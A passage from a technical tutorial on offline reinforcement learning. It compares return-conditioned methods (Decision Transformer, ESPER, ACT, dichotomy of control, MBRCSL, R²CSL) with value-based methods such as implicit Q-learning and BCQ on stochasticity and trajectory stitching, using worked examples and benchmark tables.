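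*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a one-step counterexample with two actions and two possible end states. The user requests each end state half the time. Each action leads to its own end state with probability 0.6 and to the other with probability 0.4, so the best policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

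Suppose training starts from that best policy. The next round pools the episodes from both requests and labels each with the end state it actually reached. Of the episodes that end in a given state, 60 per cent took the right action for it and 40 per cent reached it by luck. The new policy copies those proportions, so its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent. The rate stays there in further rounds, and larger samples don't raise it. "Diverge" here means that the method moves away from the best policy even when it starts there.

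Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in a later, more general analysis, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*. They showed that these methods come close to the best possible success rate if the environment is close enough to deterministic. But around some random environments, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can change performance abruptly. They treat the Decision Transformer as essentially a single round of the same procedure. For unlimited rounds, their results cover certain special cases and a version that mixes some random actions into the policy each round.

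This fits with the gamble that wins once in a thousand tries, because the analysis measures how often a policy gets the requested return, not its average return. Gambling gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of a return of exactly 1, and no policy has a higher chance.

### ESPER: conditioning on a group's average

Paster and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a conditioned policy reliably achieves a goal only if knowing the goal gives no extra information about what the environment will do. The goal "the agent gambled" meets this condition, but a return of 1 does not, because it reveals that the gamble won.

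Their method, ESPER (short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations), replaces each recorded return with an average over similar behaviour. It has three stages:

1. A network sorts trajectories into groups. Its training rewards groups that help to predict the agent's actions, and penalises groups that help a second network to predict the next state. Without the first part, it could put everything into one group.
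2. Another network learns the average return of each group.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains on these averages instead of the actual returns.

If the groups in the two small problems correspond to the actions, their average returns are 0.9 and 0.1, and a target of 0.9 selects the right action in both. But in those problems the luck is in the reward, while ESPER's penalty covers only luck in the next state. The penalty would work if winning and losing led to visibly different states. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) raises this limitation and also points out that ESPER would merge two quite different behaviours with the same average return.

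Most offline benchmarks of the time were deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem, so Paster and colleagues built their own tests. In their version of 2048, the agent scores 1 for making a 128 tile, and the data mixes random and expert play. In Connect Four, the opponent sometimes fails to play in the rightmost column, and part of the data comes from a player who always plays there, so that player's wins presumably depend on the opponent's mistakes.

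| Method | Gambling problem | Connect Four | 2048 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| ESPER | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The highest possible average is 1 in each case. Conservative Q-learning, which deliberately lowers the values of doubtful actions, solves the gambling problem but not the harder games, so averaging over luck doesn't guarantee good play when a network has to learn the values. The scores for ESPER and the Decision Transformer are their best over a range of targets, an advantage Q-learning didn't have. The paper is also inconsistent about the Decision Transformer in Connect Four, where its text gives a maximum of 0.2, not 0.8.

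ESPER's weak point is that it must learn several things before it can train a policy. If the network that predicts the next state is poor, the groups may still reflect luck. Training two networks against each other is also sensitive to settings, and different runs can produce different groups.

A high return can also be luck if the opponent was weak. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) discusses an earlier remedy, which conditions on the return against the worst-case opponent. Those worst-case returns are accurate only if the game's own transitions are deterministic, so luck can still distort them in games with dice or shuffled cards.

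### Dichotomy of control: hiding the luck from the policy

Yang and colleagues condition the policy on a learned code that summarises the next 20 steps. They constrain the code to have zero mutual information with each reward and next state, given the history and the action. This means the code adds no information about those outcomes beyond what the history and action already provide. In the second problem, the code can therefore record that the agent chose X, but not that X won.

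Earlier methods limited the total information in such a code. This is less selective, because it restricts information about the agent's own choices as much as information about luck.

To use the policy, the program samples many codes, estimates the average return for each and picks the code with the highest estimate. The method has to learn the code, the policy, a network that enforces the constraint, a distribution for sampling codes, and a value for each code. If the constraint holds exactly and all of these networks are perfect, the estimated value of a code equals the average return the policy earns with it. In practice, picking the highest of many estimates favours codes whose values are too high, even though these values come from recorded returns without bootstrapping.

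Yang and colleagues tested the second problem with 1,000 samples, varying X's share of the data from 10 to 50 per cent. Return conditioning and filtered behaviour cloning chose between X and Y at random, while dichotomy of control came close to the best possible result at every share. On FrozenLake, a grid world in which the agent sometimes slips sideways, the methods performed similarly when the data was good. With much worse data, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain cloning, while dichotomy of control still learned reasonable policies. Dichotomy of control also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with random noise in their movements.

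### ACT: conditioning on the advantage

Dynamic programming is a more familiar way to average. An action's advantage is its Q value minus the state's V value, so it measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. In the second problem, V is 0.18 under the behaviour policy, so X has an advantage of 0.72 and Y has an advantage of −0.08. In the first problem, the sure action has an advantage of 0.4 and the gamble has an advantage of −0.4.

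*ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) learns Q and V using only recorded actions, labels every recorded step with its estimated advantage, and trains a transformer to predict the action from the advantage and the history. Another network learns roughly the highest advantage in the data for each state, which becomes the target when the policy acts. In the second problem, the target would be 0.72 and the policy would choose X. Unseen actions get no label and appear in no training example.

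ACT's protection against luck depends on how it estimates the advantage. It can also use recorded rewards in place of the Q network, and at one extreme the estimate becomes the return-to-go minus V, which includes luck again. A separate setting moves V from the average outcome towards the best recorded ones, which would also favour lucky outcomes because ACT fits V to recorded rewards and next states. For the tests with random outcomes, Gao and colleagues used Q minus V and kept V at the average.

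With those choices, ACT made the 128 tile in every game of 2048, outperforming ESPER, while the Decision Transformer and filtered cloning learned weaker policies. ACT also outperformed the Decision Transformer on noisy simulated robots. Filtered cloning's scores on the robots fell sharply as training continued, because it fitted the luckiest trajectories more and more closely.

Learned values work less well when rewards arrive late. Gao and colleagues changed four deterministic robot datasets to give the whole reward at the last step. The Decision Transformer averaged 88.0 and ACT 81.7, even though ACT used the version closest to returns-to-go. Conservative Q-learning fell to 13.4. Every earlier return-to-go includes a late reward directly, whereas bootstrapping has to carry it back step by step.

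## Combining parts of different trajectories

Bootstrapping carries a reward backwards one transition at a time, and each transition can come from a different episode. A value-based learner can therefore join the beginning of one recorded trajectory to the end of another and find a better path that no episode followed. Researchers call this stitching. The twelve-episode example doesn't require stitching, because two of the episodes already go on and then take B.

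### Three states and two sources of data

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a deterministic problem with three states and two steps to explain why return conditioning cannot stitch in general. The data come from two processes. In the first, each episode begins in a start state and chooses between two actions at random. One action leads to a shared state, where this process always takes a bad action with a reward of 0. In the second, each episode begins in a side state, moves to the shared state and takes a good action with a reward of 1. With 100 episodes from each process, the dataset might contain the following.

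| Number of episodes | Path | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | start state, other action | 0 |
| 50 | start state, shared state, bad action | 0 |
| 100 | side state, shared state, good action | 1 |

The best path from the start state goes to the shared state and takes the good action, for a return of 1. No episode in the data follows this whole path, but each of its two steps appears in some episode.

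Q-learning finds this path easily. The records from the shared state set the good action's value to 1 and the bad action's value to 0. A backup then sets the value of moving from the start state to the shared state to 0 + max(1, 0) = 1, while the other action stays at 0. Every action in this calculation has records, so extrapolation error doesn't arise. (If the shared state had a third action that nobody tried, the maximum would include a guess for it, and the trouble with C would return.)

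A return-conditioned policy cannot use the same information. All 100 episodes from the start state earned 0, so the data contain no examples of a target of 1 there. With a target of 0, the policy picks each first action half the time. The target is still 0 in the shared state, so the policy takes the bad action and always earns 0. It could earn 1 half the time if the target changed from 0 in the start state to 1 in the shared state, but the usual rule of subtracting each reward from the target never makes that change.

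Conditioning on history makes the problem worse. A Decision Transformer's input includes how the agent reached the shared state, and all 50 episodes that came from the start state took the bad action. Even if the target in the shared state were set to 1, no recorded episode would match both that target and a history that begins in the start state.

Even unlimited data from the same two processes would not contain the best path, because behaviour in the shared state depends on where the episode began. In the earlier problem, the useful trajectory was possible but occurred only once in 20 billion. A single policy that chose actions from the current state alone would reach the shared state in half of its episodes from the start state and take the good action in 100 of every 150 visits, so a third of those episodes would earn 1.

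Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, proved that the problem can persist even when the data covers every action in every state. Any return-conditioned method that uses only the current state falls at least 0.5 short of the best return on some deterministic task with rewards between 0 and 1. The proof uses the fact that a return-to-go records the sum of rewards but not the individual rewards. Two tasks with different rewards can therefore give identical training data, and a method that learns the same policy for both must fail on at least one.

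Their second theorem covers Decision Transformers with any length of history. It assumes that the network mixes the actions of recorded trajectories when it receives an unfamiliar input. If two mediocre trajectories have the same return but different first actions, conditioning on a higher return does not favor either action, so the policy sometimes chooses the wrong one.

### The stitch-easy and stitch-hard tests

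A neural network might still generalise to a return that never occurred from the start state. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on the navigation task they had used for the ring of fire, with the sparse reward and an added wall that limited the paths to the goal.

The "stitch-easy" dataset has two kinds of trajectory. Some begin in the start region and move up without turning toward the goal, and others begin on the left and move to the goal. RvS, which uses only the current state, did almost as well as the value-based methods and better than filtered cloning. The Decision Transformer failed completely. It reproduced the recorded trajectories from the start region, all of which continued to the top.

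The "stitch-hard" dataset adds trajectories that begin in the start region and go right, so most of the actions recorded there lead away from the useful path. On this dataset, RvS did no better than filtered cloning. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the requested return had not produced the stitching on the easy dataset. Given an unseen return, RvS had copied the most common behaviour, which happened to lead to a place where the recorded returns indicated the way to the goal.

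TD3+BC, a value-based method, also performed poorly on the hard dataset. Its cloning term keeps the policy close to recorded actions, many of which move the agent right. Brandfonbrener and colleagues think this term and unstable training both probably contributed. Bootstrapping makes stitching possible, but a method that also penalises departures from common behaviour may be unable to take the less common actions that stitching requires.

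### What the guarantees require

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared their bound with a published value-based bound whose coverage condition applies to single transitions. For some finite $C$, the best policy must take each action in a state at most $C$ times as often as the behaviour policy does. In the three-state example, the best policy always moves from the start state to the shared state, while a quarter of the recorded episodes do so, a ratio of 4. The ratio for the good action is 2, so $C$ = 4 is enough. Return coverage for a target of 1, however, is zero.

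The value-based bound also does not require a nearly deterministic problem or a well-chosen target return, but it does require Bellman completeness. This means that for every Q function the value network can represent, it must also be able to represent that function's Bellman backup. Realizability, which only requires that the network can represent the correct Q function, is not enough.

Suppose there are two states with one action each. The first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, every reward is 0, and the discount is 0.9, so both true values are 0. The value function has a single adjustable number $w$ and outputs $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second, so it can represent the true values with $w = 0$.

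Suppose training starts at $w = 1$, which gives values of 1 and 2. A backup gives both states a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, but the function cannot output the same positive number for both. The new $w$ that minimises the squared error is

$$\arg\min_{w'} \left[(w' - 1.8)^2 + (2w' - 1.8)^2\right] = 1.08$$

Each round multiplies $w$ by 1.08, so after 100 rounds it is about 2,200, even though every reward is 0 and the data covers everything. If each state had its own parameter, the function class would be Bellman complete and the values would shrink to 0.

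Return conditioning needs only a network that can come close to the ideal policy, as in ordinary supervised learning. Value learning needs a network that can represent the Bellman backup of every function it can represent. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say that the two requirements are not directly comparable, but that the supervised one is more intuitive. It is also easier to meet, because a larger network that contains the smaller one can fit the ideal policy at least as well. A larger value network can represent more functions, but it must also represent their backups.

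Zhou and colleagues constructed a family of problems in which this gap can be arbitrarily large. The optimal Q function has a simple shape, but the rewards are jagged. Applying a backup to a network that outputs 0 everywhere gives the reward function, so a Bellman complete network must be able to represent that too. A two-layer Q network needs a number of hidden units proportional to the number of states, while a return-conditioned policy needs only a fixed number. The data covers every action in every state, so unseen actions don't cause this difference. The return-conditioned policy's advantage depends on the data containing an optimal trajectory, and a dataset that needs stitching doesn't contain one.

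### Relabelling returns with a learned value function

Several methods try to add stitching to return conditioning. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) changes the labels. It first learns a value function with conservative Q-learning, then works backwards through each trajectory and replaces the returns-to-go:

$$R_t \leftarrow r_t + \max\left(R_{t+1},\ \hat V(s_{t+1})\right)$$

Here $\hat V$ is the learned value of a state. The label uses the learned value of the next state when that is higher than the return the episode went on to earn. In the three-state example, $\hat V$ is 1 in the shared state, so the move from the start state to the shared state gets a label of 0 + max(0, 1) = 1. The bad action in the shared state keeps its label of 0. A policy that uses only the current state can now reach the reward when given a target of 1. The data still contain no episode that goes from the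 start state to the shared state and then takes the good action, so a policy that also uses the history must generalise from the episodes that came from the side state.

Relabelling reintroduces bootstrapping, and learning $\hat V$ can involve estimates for unseen actions, though conservative Q-learning deliberately lowers these estimates. The policy is still trained only on recorded actions. Suppose C still had a false value of 15 after this lowering. The label for "go on" would rise to 15, but the labels in the second state would stay at 4 for A and 10 for B. A user with a target of 15 would go on and then request a return of 15 in the second state, where no recorded action has that label. This might do less damage than choosing C directly, but the error could also make "go on" look better than a stop worth 12.

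In *Q-value Regularized Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2024) tested relabelling on Maze2D, a set of D4RL tasks. In these tasks, a ball must reach a fixed goal in a maze, and the data consists of pieces of other journeys. On the largest maze, relabelling raised the Decision Transformer's score from 2.3 to 31.0, while conservative Q-learning alone scored 49.6.

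On six robot datasets with the rewards withheld until the last step, conservative Q-learning averaged 7.2 and the original Decision Transformer averaged 50.8. The relabelled Decision Transformer averaged 43.0, so the poor value estimates had made its labels worse than the recorded ones.

### Generating the missing trajectories

Zhou and colleagues create new trajectories instead of changing the labels, using a method they call model-based return-conditioned supervised learning (MBRCSL). It trains one network to predict the next state and reward, and another to imitate the behaviour policy. Starting from recorded initial states, it samples actions from the second network and outcomes from the first to generate complete trajectories. It keeps those whose predicted return is higher than any return in the dataset and trains a return-conditioned policy on them.

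This takes advantage of the fact that an imitator that uses only the current state does not separate the two processes in the three-state example. A third of its artificial trajectories from the start state would follow the best path. (The filter would need a small change in this case, because episodes from the side state already earn 1.)

The method trains no Q function, so it does not need Bellman completeness. The model has to predict the results of the actions the imitator samples, which should mostly resemble recorded ones. The filter is the weak point because it favours trajectories whose returns the model overestimates. In the twelve-episode example, the best recorded return of 10 is already the best possible, so no accurate artificial trajectory can pass. If the imitator gave C a probability of one in a thousand and the model wrongly predicted a reward of 15 for it, only trajectories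 with C would pass, and the final policy would learn to take C. Random environments cause a similar problem because the filter would keep trajectories that had high returns by luck. Zhou and colleagues list such environments as an open problem.

The first test of MBRCSL used a maze dataset with equal numbers of two kinds of trajectory, one that reaches the goal by a detour and one that covers only the first part of the direct route. MBRCSL averaged a return of 91.5, above the highest return in the data, 71.8. The Decision Transformer averaged 57.2 and filtered cloning 54.0. MOPO, a value-based method that also uses a learned model, averaged 77.9, but its standard deviation over four runs was 41.9, against 7.1 for MBRCSL. Using larger networks did not improve the performance of the value-based methods.

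The experiments also included three simulated robot-arm tasks, each with two phases, such as opening a drawer and then taking an object out. Each recorded trajectory covers only one phase.

| Task | MBRCSL | Behaviour cloning | Conservative Q-learning | Decision Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick an object and place it | 48% | 7% | 22% | 0% |
| Open a drawer, take the object | 51% | 38% | 11% | 0% |
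| Clear a blocked drawer, take the object | 68% | 61% | 34% | 0% |

Multiplying the recorded success rates of the two phases gives about 36, 42 and 54 per cent, so MBRCSL did better on every task than running the recorded behaviours one after the other would. Its lead over cloning was large on the first task and small on the last. The cloned policy used the same network as MBRCSL's imitator, a diffusion model that can represent several actions in one state, and it already did much of the stitching on the drawer tasks.

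Generated data can also help value-based learners. *ASTRO* (2025) generates joined trajectories meant to be consistent with the environment's dynamics. It reports an average gain of 32.7 per cent across several offline algorithms on OGBench, a harder benchmark where earlier methods of this kind brought only marginal gains.

### Requesting the best recorded return in every state

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, traced the failure to the rule of subtracting each reward from the target. This rule keeps every target consistent with one recorded trajectory, so in a deterministic problem the policy can do no better than the best recorded trajectory. Their method, R²CSL, instead conditions the policy in each state on the highest return-to-go that any recorded episode earned from there.

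They proved that, in a deterministic problem with unlimited data, the result is at least as good as any policy that follows the subtraction rule with a covered target, though it may not be optimal. In the three-state example, the highest return recorded from the start state is 0, so the policy still picks its first action at random. In the shared state its target is 1 and it takes the good action, so its average return is 0.5 instead of 0.

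To close the rest of the gap, Liu and colleagues relabel the data repeatedly. Each pass sets a step's label to its reward plus either the next label in the same trajectory or the best label that any trajectory has in the next state, whichever is larger. One pass gives the move to the shared state a label of 1, which makes the policy optimal. Liu and colleagues proved that in a deterministic problem with episodes of $H$ steps, $H - 1$ passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only covered actions.

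Liu and colleagues distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass uses a quantity already available from the previous pass. The difference is slight, since the update still adds a reward to the best estimate for the next state. The method does differ from ordinary Q-learning, because it takes the best label only from recorded actions, which exclude C.

In large problems, a network has to estimate the best return for each state. One option is expectile regression, which penalises estimates that are too low more than estimates that are too high. In the second state of the twelve-episode example, three quarters of the returns are 4 and a quarter are 10. Expectile regression at a setting of 0.9 gives 8.5, a return that no episode achieved, while quantile regression at the same setting gives 10. The setting has to be higher when good returns are rarer. In a simulated maze, 0.95 produced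 stitching when 10 per cent of trajectories reached the goal, but 0.99 was necessary when only 1 per cent did.

On nine D4RL robot datasets, the quantile version with RvS's network averaged 66.9, while RvS averaged 58.2 with the best of three fixed targets. The gain was smaller with a transformer, from 74.7 to 76.5 at best. These tests used the version without repeated relabelling. On the medium-sized AntMaze tasks, which require much more stitching, this version scored below 4 out of 100 with either network.

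R²CSL also has the problem with luck. In the gamble from the previous section, the highest recorded return is 1, so the policy would gamble every time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy their method aims for can be arbitrarily bad in a random environment.

### Conditioning on a Q value

GCReinSL, introduced in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (Lei, Zhuang et al., 2025), is mainly for tasks that require reaching a given goal. In these tasks, the Q value of an action is the probability of reaching the goal afterwards, with later arrivals counting for less. GCReinSL estimates this probability for the behaviour policy without bootstrapping, using a generative model trained on the states that followed each recorded action. The policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state, the goal and this Q value. When it acts,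 a network trained by expectile regression gives it roughly the highest Q value among the recorded actions.

Neither part needs the value of an unseen action. The Q values label recorded actions, and the network that predicts the highest Q value receives no action as input. However, the labels describe the behaviour policy, so they allow only one step of improvement. In the twelve-episode example, the behaviour policy's value for "go on" is 5.5. If stopping gave 6 instead of 5, a policy conditioned on the highest value would stop, although going on and taking B gives 10.

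How this produces stitching is also less clear than it seems. In an example from Lei and colleagues, two trajectories cross in one state, and only one of them continues to the goal. They assign a probability of 1/2 to reaching the goal from the start of the other trajectory. That is right for a single policy that chooses actions based on the current state, but no recorded trajectory with that start reached the goal, so an average over the records would be 0. The generative model must therefore generalise across trajectories to produce a value near 1/2.

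Such generalisation seems to happen. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) reports that Monte Carlo methods can also stitch when they use neural networks, and that network size may matter more than bootstrapping. In Lei and colleagues' tests, GCReinSL raised the success rates of both RvS and the Decision Transformer on every maze task. Its total over six AntMaze datasets was 316.4, against 126.3 for the Decision Transformer and 432.0 for implicit Q-learning, which bootstraps.

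A rival approach trains policies on extra goals taken from other trajectories. In one maze, Lei and colleagues found that this often sent the agent through walls, which they attribute to goals outside the data. *QHyer* (2026) gives another reason to replace returns with Q values. When the only reward is at the goal, every failed trajectory has the same return-to-go, whether it nearly reached the goal or made no progress. QHyer also estimates Q values without bootstrapping.

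### Pushing predicted actions towards higher Q values

The transformer of Hu and colleagues, QT, uses a Q function more directly. It subtracts a Q term from the Decision Transformer's training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DT}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, \pi(\tau))\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{DT}}$ is the squared difference between predicted and recorded actions, $\pi(\tau)$ is the action the transformer predicts from the recent history, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the Q term. Training backpropagates the gradient of Q through the predicted action, which moves the transformer's predictions towards actions with higher Q-values.

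QT depends on Q values of predicted actions, which may not be in the data, in three places. The first is this loss. The second is the Q function's training target, which adds several recorded rewards to the value of an action predicted by a slowly updated copy of the policy. The third is action selection at test time, when QT generates actions for several target returns and takes the one with the highest Q value. To limit overestimation, QT trains two Q functions and uses the lower of their values in the training target.

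Hu and colleagues present a theorem that the best policy for this loss never takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes. Squared error alone does not ensure this. Suppose every recorded action in a state is a motor force of 0.2, and Q rises by 4 for each unit of force. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is smallest at a force of 0.4, which is not in the data. A false slope in Q would have the same effect as a true one. The squared-error term limits how far the policy can move from the recorded actions, but it doesn't prevent the policy from choosing unseen ones.

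The Q terms nevertheless improved results. On a Walker2d dataset of mixed quality, the transformer scored 79.4 without a Q function, 87.6 when it used Q values only to choose among candidate actions, and 97.7 when it used the Q term only in training. Using both gave 98.5. Replacing the multi-step targets with one-step targets lowered that last score to 85.6, so the accuracy of the Q function mattered.

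*Value-Guided Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) trains the Q function more cautiously. Its targets add several recorded rewards to the V value of a recorded state, and the V function learns only from recorded actions. This prevents false values of predicted actions from spreading through the targets, which can happen in QT. The policy loss gives more weight to recorded actions with a high advantage, but it also has a Q term like QT's, which involves predicted actions. During use, the program generates candidate actions for several target returns, predicts states and actions five steps ahead for each, and takes the candidate with the highest total Q value.

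The Maze2D scores below come from Hu and colleagues, except for the last row, which comes from Zheng and colleagues.

| Method | Small maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision Transformer | 31.0 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| Q-learning Decision Transformer | 57.3 | 13.3 | 31.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 94.7 | 41.8 | 49.6 |
| QT | 105.4 | 172.0 | 240.1 |
| Value-Guided Decision Transformer | 88.0 | 60.3 | not reported |

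Zheng and colleagues also compared their method with the Elastic Decision Transformer, which addresses the problem with history without using a Q function to choose actions. It shortens the history when doing so allows a higher predicted return, so in the three-state example it could drop the start state from its history. Over six robot datasets, it averaged 63.4, compared with 53.6 for the Q-learning Decision Transformer and 73.6 for the Value-Guided Decision Transformer.

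They also trained versions of their method with parts removed. On the medium maze, advantage weighting alone, which uses only recorded actions, scored 12.1, little better than the plain Decision Transformer. The Q term alone scored 30.5, and the two together scored 40.5. Also choosing among candidate actions raised the score to 60.3. Most of the improvement on this maze therefore came from the parts that evaluate predicted actions.

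## Learning Q and V functions from recorded actions only

Q-learning's target takes the maximum over every action in the next state, so action C's false value of 15 entered the estimate for "go on". A value-based learner can prevent this by dropping the maximum or by taking it over recorded actions only.

### One step from the behaviour policy

The simplest approach is to learn how good the behaviour policy was and then improve on that policy once. A V function can learn this directly from the returns-to-go by minimizing the squared difference between its output and the return that followed each recorded state. With the twelve episodes, it learns the same averages as before, 5.33 and 5.5, and has no value for C.

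Choosing between actions takes a Q function. It can also learn from returns-to-go, or it can bootstrap from the action that the behaviour policy actually took next:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

The name of this update, SARSA, comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. The value of "go on" again settles at 5.5.

One step of policy improvement then takes the action with the highest value in each state. Going on has a higher value than stopping (5.5 versus 5), and B has a higher value than A (10 versus 4), so the new policy goes on, takes B and gets a return of 10.

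That works only if the comparison leaves out C. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) point out that even a single improvement step requires extrapolation. Their Q function learns from recorded actions, but the final policy compares every action, including those nobody took. They therefore add a ranking penalty during training. It applies whenever another action's value exceeds the recorded action's value or falls less than a set margin below it, and it is weighted far more heavily in episodes with high returns. In the example, it would mostly push A and C below B. On a standard collection of Atari datasets, this method outscored the other offline methods they tried.

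Another option is to clone the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. Advantage-weighted regression maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\left[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}\, \log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour good actions. In the second state, B has an advantage of 4.5 and A has an advantage of −1.5. With $\beta = 1$ the policy takes B more than 99 per cent of the time, but it still stops 23 per cent of the time in the start state, where the two values are close, and its average return is 8.80. With $\beta = 10$ the average return is 9.98. C never appears as a training example, so its value doesn't matter.

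### A good action hidden in an average

One step isn't always enough. Suppose seven of the eight episodes that go on take A and one takes B. The behaviour policy's value for "go on" is then (7 × 4 + 10) / 8 = 4.75, which is less than the 5 for stopping, so the learner stops. It has correctly learned that B is worth 10, but its value for "go on" is calculated as if the behaviour policy will make the next choice.

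A second round of improvement would fix this. The improved policy takes B in the second state, so its value for "go on" is 10, and the next policy goes on. But the second round has to bootstrap from the improved policy's actions, which is dangerous if that policy has become more likely to take C.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2021) compared one step of policy improvement with repeated improvement on D4RL datasets. Both versions used the same reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty, which discourages the policy from taking actions that the behaviour policy rarely took. The iterative version alternated small updates to the Q function and the policy.

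| Dataset | One step | Iterative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 102.1 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| Walker2d, random | 6.1 | 5.1 |

The one-step method was ahead on all three medium datasets, which fits the argument that repeated optimisation exploits the same errors again and again. It was also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty, which is hard to tune offline. (The researchers themselves tried six strengths and used the simulator to compare them.)

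Random data reversed the result on HalfCheetah, though both scores were poor. A random policy's values describe what happens when every later action is random too, so they can make a good first action look bad, as in the seven-to-one example. Random actions also cover more of the possibilities, which makes it easier to evaluate a new policy correctly. When the researchers mixed random and medium-quality trajectories, the one-step method needed surprisingly little medium data to score higher. They give no precise rule for when each approach works better.

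The one-step method in this table learned its Q function only from recorded actions, but it trained its policy using the Q values of actions that the policy itself sampled. A version that only reweighted recorded actions scored lower on the medium Hopper data (56.7 against 83.3) but higher on a Hopper dataset of mixed quality (94.1 against 71.0).

### A maximum over recorded actions

In the seven-to-one example, the largest value among the recorded actions in the second state is still 10, because B was recorded once. A learner that used this maximum in its targets would assign "go on" a value of 10 and still ignore C.

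With a short list of actions, a program can look up which ones occur in each state. With robots this fails, because hardly any state occurs twice, so each recorded state has just one recorded action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, get round this by training a V function to predict a value near the top of the recorded range, and letting the network generalise between similar states. Their loss is

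$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\right| u^2\,\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. The squared error has weight $\tau$ when a recorded action's Q value is above the current V, and $1-\tau$ when it is below. This weighting, called expectile regression, moves V up towards the Q values of the better actions. GCReinSL uses it to approximate the highest recorded Q value.

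In the second state with six A's and two B's, the loss is smallest where the upward and downward pulls balance:

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{4}\,(10 - V) = 0.1 \times \tfrac{3}{4}\,(V - 4)$$

which gives $V = 8.5$, as expectile regression on the returns did. Other settings and mixtures give the following values.

| Setting $\tau$ | Six A's, two B's | Seven A's, one B | 99 A's, one B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
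| 0.5 (the average) | 5.50 | 4.75 | 4.06 |
| 0.7 | 6.63 | 5.50 | 4.14 |
| 0.9 | 8.50 | 7.38 | 4.50 |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.60 | 7.00 |
| Maximum over recorded actions | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The seven-to-one learner continues at 0.7 or above, because the value is then more than 5. If B occurs once in a hundred visits, even 0.9 doesn't bring the value above 5.

The Q function then learns by ordinary squared error with the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. Training alternates between the two functions, and advantage-weighted regression produces the policy without affecting the values. Training never evaluates Q or the policy on an unseen action. Kostrikov and colleagues proved that, with exact fitting, V rises with $\tau$ and approaches the best value over the actions that the behaviour policy sometimes takes.

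Implicit Q-learning fits a separate V because applying the uneven loss directly to Q's targets would overvalue actions that occasionally get lucky. Take the earlier choice between a sure 0.9 and a gamble that yields 1 a tenth of the time. With $\tau = 0.99$, the uneven loss applied to the gamble's recorded outcomes gives it a value of about 0.92, so the learner would gamble. Implicit Q-learning instead averages over outcomes when it fits Q, which gives 0.1 for the gamble, and uses the uneven loss only to compare actions when it fits V.

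According to Rawat, a higher $\tau$ makes better use of the best recorded actions but puts more trust in the noise of a finite sample, because a recorded action with an overestimated value also pulls V up. Higher settings are also harder to fit. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for mazes and 0.7 for simulated walking robots. In one set of tests, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high setting cut implicit Q-learning's total return by 16.2 per cent.

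The results depend on whether the data already contains good complete trajectories. On nine D4RL datasets from walking robots, Kostrikov and colleagues report nearly equal totals of 692.4 for implicit Q-learning and 684.6 for a one-step method. On six AntMaze datasets, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze and the learner has to combine parts of different recorded routes, implicit Q-learning totaled 378.0 and the one-step method 125.3. In the medium and large mazes, the one-step method scored almost nothing, while implicit Q-learning scored between 39.6 and 71.2.

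A small maze shows the reason. Its dataset held one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones, and a quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random state. The one-step method's values shrank too quickly with distance from the goal because they averaged over mostly random behavior, and the resulting policy was poor. Implicit Q-learning with $\tau = 0.95$ learned values close to the optimal ones.

### Constraints and pessimism

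Older remedies still evaluate actions that may not be in the data, but they limit the resulting errors. One is batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed in the 2019 paper that named extrapolation error. BCQ restricts which actions the maximum can consider. With a table of values, it considers only the actions recorded in each state. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic problem, the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. In the example, BCQ gives "go on" a value of 10.

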